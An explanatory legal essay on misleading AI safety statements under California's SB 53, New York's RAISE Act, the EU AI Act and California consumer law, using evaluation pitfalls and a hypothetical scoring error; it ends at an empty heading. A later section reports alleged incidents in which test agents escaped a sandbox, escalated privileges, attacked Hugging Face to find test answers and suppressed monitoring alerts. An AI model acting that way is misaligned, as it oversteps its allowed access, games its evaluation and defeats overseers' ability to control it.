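# What reasonable precautions against misleading safety reporting should mean for AI developers

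## What is an AI safety statement, and how can it come to be wrong?

An AI safety statement is a claim that an AI developer makes, to the public or to a regulator, about how dangerous its models are, how well its safeguards work or whether it has followed its own safety rules. Governments, customers and investors rely on these claims because few outsiders can run the tests themselves. California forbids safety statements that are materially false or misleading, and New York will do so from January 2027, but both states excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Courts have not yet settled what a developer must do to qualify for that excuse. The nearest guidance comes from older law on due diligence and on when a company counts as knowing what its staff know, and applying it to AI requires some understanding of how safety statements are written.

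Some safety statements only report a measurement, such as a test score. Others are judgements that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call the first kind descriptive and the second normative. They find that developers publish the least supporting material for the normative claims, which matter most.

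### The documents

A frontier AI framework is a standing document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, requires one from every company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, meaning the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Much of a framework describes what the company does, so it can be wrong because the company does something else.

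A system card reports the tests and safeguards for a particular model. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" with each new frontier model. The report must summarize the risk assessments and their results, and the developer may include it in the system card. Some companies also issue a risk report covering all their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company publishes a card with every release and a risk report on a separate schedule, and that each card updates the most recent risk report. The August 2026 risk report described Anthropic's models as of July 15, so its information was already some weeks old when the Mythos 5.1 card relied on it in September.

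Developers also send reports to regulators. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) puts New York's limit at 72 hours and the European Union's at two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Developers write these reports quickly and with incomplete facts, and SB 53 allows them to amend a report later. Large developers also send the Office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made those internal-use assessments public; a California Legislature analysis records the change to confidential summaries. An outside reader who could spot a mistake in a summary may therefore never see it.

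Safety statements also include blog posts, interviews and remarks by executives. SB 53's ban covers any "statement" on catastrophic risk, whatever its form. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's post about its preparations for a safe release of GPT-6 Astra, made claims about the model before its system card existed. Informal assurances can also end up in court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about monitoring its models and testing them in secure environments.

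### From a test to a published sentence

A developer might want to publish the sentence "this model does not cross our biological-weapons threshold". Anthropic published a similar claim about Mythos 5.1. Its threshold, called CB-2, concerns models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.

Nobody can test that directly, so a test has to measure a stand-in. Anthropic had specialists plan attacks with the model's help and rate how useful it was, ran a planning exercise for biologists, and gave the model two automated tasks in biological sequence design and prediction. A stand-in can measure the wrong thing, and Anthropic suspects that one of its own does. That test measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic doubts that a good score means the DNA would work, and plans to drop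 the test. Another design error is to set the pass mark after the results are in, when it is tempting to choose one that fits them. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting evaluations in high-stakes fields, reports a version of this error in its own trial. The team had set no minimum scores beforehand, and a uniform minimum of 0.80 would have failed the system on two measures.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. When they are testing for a dangerous ability, weak elicitation makes the model look safer than it is. A refusal can look much like inability, so Anthropic gave its red-teamers (the people probing the model for dangerous help) an earlier, "helpful-only" version without the usual harmlessness safeguards. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed, though Anthropic thinks the effect was too small to change its conclusions.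 Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, rose from 42% to 95% after the company's engineers fixed faults in the test and used a less restrictive scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's developers, confirms that the model did far better with the new scaffold, especially after they corrected some grading errors.

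Scoring can also go wrong over trivial differences in how an answer is written. The CORE-Bench grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark grader that failed "5 dollars" and "$5.00" when the correct answer was "$5". Human graders can disagree with each other. Two of the chemistry experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale that runs to four. Developers have a reason to investigate an unfairly low score on a test of useful skill, because it makes their model look worse, but they have less reason to do so on a test of dangerous skill, where a low score is good news.

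Next, someone has to judge whether the results show that the model crosses the threshold, and comparing numbers is rarely enough to decide this. The main risk at this stage is drawing a firmer conclusion than the results support. For CB-1, a lower threshold that concerns known weapons, Anthropic had named the scores it would consider notable. Mythos 5.1 passed 0.80 on both long virology tasks (0.81 and 0.87) and scored 0.58 on a virology question set where experts averaged 0.221, but it met every criterion of the DNA-screening test for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model "may" cross CB-1. The CB-2 evidence was harder to interpret. In the biologists' exercise, graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists' plans, which might suggest that the model was filling the gap in expertise. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2, citing its weak original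 ideas, its poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It held this view "with some uncertainty", and in the card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 it had called the same judgement much less clear than for previous models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments.

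The judgement is then written up, usually by people who were not closely involved in the test. At OpenAI, separate research teams calculate their own figures and pass them to a central team for publication, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Labels and attributions can go wrong in this sort of handover. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings, which had not matched the group's latest report. A reader of the same card, in *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, pointed to a chart captioned "Dishonesty rate" on which the new model scored highest, at 80%; the context suggested that the chart actually showed honesty. Qualifications are easier to lose than labels. *When an Evaluation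 Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) studies how a score becomes a public claim about capability, release or remaining risk.

Editing can make a safety statement wrong. When OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 2026, its announcement first gave the model a hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) of 4.2%. By early evening the figure was 2%, and by the next evening it was 4.2% again. OpenAI also changed an older model's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered changing it back because the higher figure came from a reasoning setting that customers could not buy. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and set-up, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate. That is plausible, and some of the changes favoured a competitor. Still, each new number may come from a test run under different conditions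 from those the surrounding sentence describes.

The last step is approval, when a manager or committee confirms the text. The approver usually sees the finished document but not the test logs. Somebody may edit the text after it is approved, or the approver may never hear of a doubt that a colleague recorded weeks before. Approval also doesn't correct errors that nobody has noticed. For example, nineteen days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised its figures on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, because it had run them with a misconfiguration.

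### Four ways of being wrong

The simplest case is a false statement of fact, where the developer reports a score, date or procedure that the record contradicts, as with the HealthBench figures.

An unsupported opinion is harder to prove wrong, because no single measurement refutes it. "The model is below the threshold" is partly a judgement, and a developer may sincerely believe it without having the evidence a reader would assume it has. A company's wording shows how strong a claim it is making. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model; in September it stated without qualification that Astra met the Critical threshold. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an opinion is supported. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a claim that external testers found no weapons-related help above a threshold, and note that developers almost never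 publish the test protocol or the reason for the threshold.

A statement can mislead by omission even if every word is accurate. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a particularly powerful set of tools, and 63% with the standard set. A reader who saw only the higher score would get the wrong idea of the model, so the conditions should be reported with the score. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, because existing reports often give outsiders too little information to judge a test's quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers give bodies such as national AI safety institutes fuller details than they publish. SB 53 permits developers to redact information for reasons including trade secrets and public safety, if they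 describe and justify the redactions where they can.

Finally, a statement may be true when it is published and become untrue later. In its card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter users' queries without telling them, to avoid helping to develop rival frontier models. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that after an outcry the company changed the practice within 48 hours, which left the card's description out of date. Risk assessments can also go out of date. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, because of incidents that had come to light since the earlier rating.

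### The ladder of fault

Whether the law punishes a wrong statement often depends on how the speaker came to make it. Lawyers roughly rank the possibilities, and the example of a grocer whose scale gives short weight can illustrate the ranking.

Under strict liability, the grocer is liable for the short weight however carefully he looked after the scale. Some strict liability laws allow a due diligence defence, which lets him avoid liability if he proves that he took reasonable care. He is negligent if he failed to take the care that a reasonable grocer would have taken, for instance by never checking the scale, even if he had no idea that anything was wrong. He is reckless if he ignores a risk that he saw or that was too obvious to miss, for instance if customers have complained and he suspects the scale but goes on selling. The highest level of fault is knowledge, which means he uses the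 scale knowing that it is wrong. US securities lawyers use "scienter" to mean an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness about the truth.

Higher degrees of fault are harder to establish for a company than for a grocer, because one employee may know the scale is wrong while another serves the customer.

### A hypothetical case

The case below is invented. Later sections return to it, so the figures are worth having in one place.

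A developer's framework sets a biological-weapons threshold at 50% on a test of 200 questions. The developer records 62 correct answers, or 31%, and publishes a system card stating that the model is below the threshold. But a fault in the scoring software had marked 54 correct answers as wrong, so the model had answered 116 questions correctly, or 58%.

| | Correct answers out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|
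| Threshold | 100 | 50% |
| Recorded result | 62 | 31% |
| Correct answers marked wrong | 54 | 27 percentage points |
| True result | 116 | 58% |

Eight days before publication, an engineer at the company had noticed an anomaly in the scoring and logged it.

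## Which laws forbid misleading safety statements, and when do they excuse a mistake?

In the hypothetical case, the developer published a score of 31% when the true score was 58%. Several laws could apply to that mistake, but they differ on whether honesty and care excuse it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act excuse a wrong statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. The EU AI Act excuses the mistake unless the developer was at least negligent. California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers all kinds of businesses, can apply even to a company that took every care.

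### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added section 22757.12(e) to the state's Business and Professions Code, effective January 1, 2026. The section forbids any "frontier developer" from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the act's computing threshold. The section also forbids large frontier developers, those that also exceed the revenue threshold, from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their own frameworks.

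SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that statute.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the ban considerably. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The hypothetical developer's claim about biological weapons falls well within the ban. OpenAI's shifting figures for Astra's hallucination rate and its wrong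 HealthBench scores probably do not, because they concerned general reliability and medical knowledge.

SB 53 does not define "materially". In other areas of law, a false statement is usually material if a reasonable person would probably have considered it important when making a decision. Suppose the scoring fault had missed only four of the hypothetical model's correct answers, so that the true score was 33% rather than the published 31%. That figure would be false, but the model would still be well below the 50% threshold, and the error would probably be immaterial. A true score of 58% puts the model above the threshold. A true score of 45% would be harder to classify. A customer might not care, but a biosecurity official would want to know that the model was close to the threshold. In its findings, the Legislature describes accurate information as owed to both the government and the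 public, so a court could reasonably consider the official's view as well as the customer's.

The exception protects a statement if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer must meet both conditions. Good faith requires honest belief, so an executive who publishes a well-supported figure while privately thinking it wrong does not act in good faith. Reasonableness is objective, so an executive who sincerely believes that an untested model is safe can still fail to qualify. The California Legislature drew a similar distinction elsewhere in the act. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use a developer's internal reporting channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" to be protected against retaliation.

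What makes a statement reasonable is less clear. Read literally, the exception requires the statement to be reasonable, not the company's procedures. A developer could argue that "below the threshold" was a reasonable conclusion from a recorded score of 31%, even if nobody had checked the scoring software. The Attorney General could reply that the circumstances include how easily someone could have checked it. The Attorney General's reading seems better, because the developer's would let a company improve its legal position by looking less carefully. It also has some support in the act's findings, which include a concern about AI developed without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution" and an expectation that developers take due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But the findings are about building and releasing models, and a court might not extend them to describing models.

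The exception is in the past tense, which suggests that a court should judge the statement by what the developer could have known at the time. A fault found later would not make an earlier statement unreasonable. SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to correct a system card. But if the developer repeats the 31% figure after finding the fault, it makes a new statement, which would be hard to defend as reasonable.

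The good-faith exception also applies only to the ban on misleading statements. Under the act, the Attorney General can also seek penalties if a company fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, and none of these violations has a good-faith exception. In the hypothetical case, the framework called for stronger safeguards at 50%. If the model scored 58% and the developer released it without those safeguards, the developer may have breached its framework even if its false statement was excusable. Its honesty might only reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

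### How the exception entered the bill

Lawmakers added the exception late, as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns, according to a September 11, 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The analysis also lists dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

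Lawmakers removed the outside check on whether a developer was following the law, and they made liability for misleading statements depend on whether the developer had been reasonable. These changes matter more together than separately. The committee's analysis gives no examples of a reasonable statement and doesn't explain what evidence a developer should have.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet complained in a joint letter that a developer could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They asked that developers get at least 60 days to fix violations before any penalty. The enacted law contains no such period, so a developer that makes an honest mistake in a safety statement has to rely on the good-faith exception.

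### Who has to prove that a statement was reasonable?

SB 53 does not assign the burden of proof for the exception, and no court appears to have decided who bears it. The committee's analysis describes the exception in two ways that lead to different answers. Its list of amendments treats good-faith, reasonable statements as exempt from the prohibition, while its summary of the bill treats them as outside the meaning of "materially false or misleading statement".

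If the provision is an exemption, the developer would normally have to prove that it qualifies. The California Supreme Court applied that general rule in *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010), a case about an exemption from a different statute. If the provision is part of the definition, the Attorney General would have to prove that the statement was dishonest or unreasonable.

The enacted text looks more like an exemption, since it puts the ban in one paragraph and the exception in another. A practical argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it holds the test logs, drafts and internal messages. But the same act expressly makes developers prove their case in some retaliation disputes, and to a demanding standard. A developer could argue that lawmakers would have been equally explicit here if they had wanted developers to bear the burden.

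The burden of proof matters most when records are missing. If the hypothetical developer has no record of whether anyone tested the scoring software before the evaluation, it would probably lose if it had to prove that its statement was reasonable. The Attorney General might lose if the state had to prove that the statement was unreasonable. Until a court rules on who bears the burden, a prudent developer should assume that it will have to produce the evidence.

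### New York and Illinois

New York's original ban on misleading safety statements was narrower. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 only banned developers from "knowingly" misleading readers in documents produced under the act. A developer that misled readers through carelessness would not have broken that rule.

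On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed a rewritten version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies California's ban and exception almost word for word. It drops the word "knowingly", so carelessness can now be enough for liability, and it no longer limits the ban to documents that the act requires. Lawmakers softened the act in other ways. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. New York also dropped its requirement for an annual independent audit.

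New York may settle the meaning of "reasonable" sooner than California, because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's analysis, contrasts this with California, whose agency has no such general power. The New York department could specify what a developer should check before publishing a test result. It has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, so it has experience writing rules about technical controls. The state is also preparing to enforce the act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17.

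The exception should be particularly useful for incident reports, which New York requires within 72 hours. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a critique of the original version, warned that developers would have to choose between filing an inaccurate report and filing a late one, and found no protection for good-faith preliminary reports that later proved wrong. The rewritten act lets developers amend their reports. A preliminary account of a catastrophic risk should also qualify for the exception if it was reasonable on the facts available within 72 hours, especially if the developer stated plainly what it didn't yet know.

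Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also bans materially false or misleading statements, with a good-faith exception and the same maximum penalties as New York (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois kept a safeguard that California and New York gave up, requiring large developers to have an independent auditor examine their compliance every year from January 1, 2028. An audit could give a court outside evidence of how carefully a developer had worked.

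### The EU AI Act

EU law requires fault for an offence, so it has no equivalent of the good-faith exception. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models if they "intentionally or negligently" break the rules. It can also fine providers that supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, far more than any single penalty under the state laws.

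The information offence is narrower than the American bans because it covers what a provider tells the Commission, not what it tells the public. The hypothetical developer would not commit this offence just by publishing its 31% score in a blog post, but it could by giving the same figure to the Commission in answer to a formal request. However, the offence expressly covers omissions through the word "incomplete". The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds intent or negligence, so the provider does not initially have to prove that it was careful.

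The EU's merger rules use the same words about intent and negligence as Article 101. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million under those rules for supplying incorrect or misleading information during the review of its purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had said in 2014 that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission found that such matching was already technically possible and that Facebook's staff knew it. Facebook said the errors were unintentional. The case suggests that the Commission will consider what technical staff knew as well as what the people who signed the answer knew, though it does not decide how Article 101 applies to AI evaluations.

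On the AI Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to impose fines under Article 101 since August 2, 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models began.

### California's general consumer law

SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, and two older Californian laws could apply to the same safety statement.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the person suing doesn't have to prove that the company was careless or intended to deceive anyone. This is close to strict liability. The False Advertising Law is less strict. It covers untrue or misleading advertising claims only if the company knew they were wrong or would have known with reasonable care. This negligence standard resembles the reasonableness test in SB 53.

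A developer that qualifies for SB 53's exception could still be liable under the Unfair Competition Law. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that another statute blocks a claim under that law only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct, and that failing to forbid conduct is not the same as permitting it. SB 53 says only that its own ban "does not apply" to a reasonable, good-faith statement, which looks more like failing to forbid the statement than permitting it. This argument is by analogy, because *Cel-Tech* was about cell phone sales and no court appears to have applied it to SB 53.

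In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court treated Nike's press releases and letters defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech to which both consumer laws could apply. The ruling makes it harder for a developer to argue that a system card falls outside these laws because it is a technical document and not an advertisement. A system card that reassures potential customers has a similar commercial purpose to Nike's statements, although much of its content is more technical.

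Members of the public can sue under these laws only if they have lost money or property. The Attorney General and certain local prosecutors need not show a loss, and they can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. A single campaign can involve thousands of violations, so the total can exceed SB 53's $1 million. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. These older laws may therefore be a greater financial threat than SB 53, and the Attorney General has already sued OpenAI over some of its safety assurances.

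### Has federal law displaced the state rules?

As of early December 2026, no federal law appears to have preempted (displaced) these state rules, although the White House and members of Congress have tried to limit state regulation of AI.

President Trump's executive order on a national AI policy directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT considers the California and New York laws prime targets. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the federal government would need a court ruling or an act of Congress. A draft House AI bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported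 on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

Control of Congress passes to the Democrats in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the result could lead to a federal standard. The wording of any such standard would determine how much of the state rules remains in force. A federal law that displaced only state rules about AI might leave the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law in force, because they apply to every business. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

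### Do these laws reward silence?

If publishing a precise test score can lead to a $1 million penalty, a developer's lawyers may prefer to give a vague assurance, or to say nothing and so avoid any risk of misleading someone. The public would then learn less about dangerous models as a result of a law that was meant to inform it.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries, so they cannot lawfully say nothing. A framework must cover ten subjects, and a summary must include the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Failing to publish a compliant document carries the same maximum penalty as making a misleading statement. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. They do not have to discuss catastrophic risk, but SB 53's ban on misleading statements gives them little extra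 reason to avoid the subject, because the law does not penalize them for breaking the ban.

The objection is stronger when it concerns vagueness. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures, and the final text encourages but does not require developers to match the industry's best practices. The hypothetical developer might have written only that it had tested the model for biological risk and found the result acceptable. That might well pass as a summary, yet it would give outsiders no score to question. The developer would still face legal risk, because a reader would infer that the model was below the threshold, but the mistake would be harder to detect.

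New York goes a little further by requiring frameworks to describe a developer's methods "in detail". This requirement doesn't cover the summaries of test results, where a scoring error would mislead readers. The state's new AI office can add reporting requirements, however, so it could demand fuller results.

The good-faith exception gives developers some reason to be specific, because a company that has checked its figures and disclosed its doubts can more easily show that its statement was reasonable. When Anthropic said it held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", it told readers not to treat the conclusion as firm, which should make the statement easier to defend. Developers could abuse this by attaching the same caveats to everything, but a general warning about uncertainty should not excuse a score that a routine check would have corrected.

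When Anthropic supported SB 53, it argued nearly the opposite of the objection. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, it warned that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, since it already published much of what the law would make its rivals publish. Its argument is still persuasive for the documents SB 53 requires, but it is weaker for voluntary material, such as full test results, blog posts and interviews, where a cautious company can still say less.

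### The laws compared

| Law | Fault standard | Burden of proof | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Excuses statements that were made in good faith and reasonable | Unsettled; probably on the developer to prove the exception | Attorney General | $1 million per violation; large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Unsettled | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; large developers only |
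| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from January 1, 2027) | Good-faith exception | Unsettled | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intent or negligence | On the Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | No fault needed | On the plaintiff to prove a likelihood of deception | Attorney General, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | $2,500 per violation, in public prosecutors' cases only |
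| California, False Advertising Law | Knowledge or negligence | On the plaintiff | Same as the Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, in public prosecutors' cases only |

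## Which statements by AI developers have been challenged so far?

Attorneys general, advocacy groups, outside evaluators and academics have all challenged safety statements. The most important challenge so far is the lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the company's assurances that it monitored its models and tested them securely. No dispute described here has yet produced a ruling on when a safety statement is reasonable. Most of the disputes concern a promise that a developer allegedly broke or a fact that it left out, and few concern a wrong test score.

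### Assurances about monitoring and secure testing

California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure "sandboxes", isolated environments that a model should not be able to leave. He alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept running tests despite evidence that its defences were too weak.

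The main example concerns an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* sets out the company's account. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran in a sandbox whose only route to the internet was through an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained higher privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in with stolen credentials and other methods.

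Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the state's figures, about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

OpenAI does not deny that its models escaped. The harder question is whether it should have known its assurances were wrong when it gave them. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had left the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring such signs suggests recklessness, while missing them is usually negligence at most. In a later newsletter, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details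 of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta made the harsher claim that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", meaning warning signs that oblige a careful person to investigate.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. That may help the company show it did not knowingly mislead anyone, but it also undermines any assurance of constant oversight.

OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. This is weaker evidence against the company than it sounds, because testers can't measure a model's full ability if it refuses the task. But without the filters, the sandbox and the monitoring were the main protection, and OpenAI had vouched for both.

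Bonta also says that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the state's description of the admission, and the complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control. Other incidents in the introduction include unauthorized access to foreign government databases of health information, and an attack that gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. The dates of the losses of control matter as much as their seriousness. One that happened before OpenAI gave an assurance could make that assurance false, whereas a later one could not do so by itself, although it might reveal a weakness that had existed all along.

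Headwaters Wire reports a more specific allegation by the state, that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. Because that document is OpenAI's frontier AI framework, a court could compare a published commitment with what the company did. The more general assurances are harder to test, and their exact wording could decide the case, since "we monitor every test run" is a claim of fact while "we use robust monitoring" could describe many different systems. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that evaluation nonprofits such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. A customer who read about constant oversight might have assumed that people were doing it.

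*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes another part of the state's evidence. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures suggest that the monitoring was weaker than a reader might have assumed, but they don't show what OpenAI knew before July.

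### The claims against OpenAI, and its reply

The caption of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the rate under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" practices and so lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute.

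The older law has advantages for the state. OpenAI could not escape liability just by showing that its assurances were honest and reasonable, and the state would not have to connect them to catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that a general remark about sandboxes was not about catastrophic risk. However, the alleged monitoring failure seems to fit SB 53's separate penalty for breaking a framework, which has no good-faith exception.

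The public nuisance claim is different because it concerns the danger that OpenAI's conduct poses to the public, whatever the company said about it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta comparing AI models to cars and toys, which he says nobody should build or test without proper safeguards. A court could accept that argument and order changes without deciding whether any safety statement was misleading. Such a ruling would give other developers little guidance on how to write a system card.

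OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. These points mostly concern what OpenAI did after the attack, and they do not defend its earlier assurances. The point about other labs could hurt OpenAI, because if the whole industry knew that models might escape, a careful company had more reason to check its sandbox before calling it secure.

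The two sides also disagree about how far OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Pusateri says that the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to do so. Cooperation matters because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about its safety statements, such as test logs and internal warnings. The case is at an early stage and the state's allegations are unproven. California is seeking penalties, an injunction and the surrender of profits from the practices it challenges.

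Other states besides California are pressing OpenAI about the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that the state has joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from the company. It describes the model as "released", which appears to be an error, since both California and OpenAI describe an internal test.

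Other state suits against OpenAI concern harm to ordinary users. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so" and a footnote citing OpenAI's page on parental controls. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said OpenAI and Altman "ignored internal and external safety warnings" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

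*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14, using the same lawyers and much of the same text. They accuse OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults through ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model. Claims about parental controls are outside SB 53 because they do not concern catastrophic risk. Still, these cases could produce useful rulings on what a company must do about internal warnings before it reassures the public.

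### Developers' own warnings as evidence

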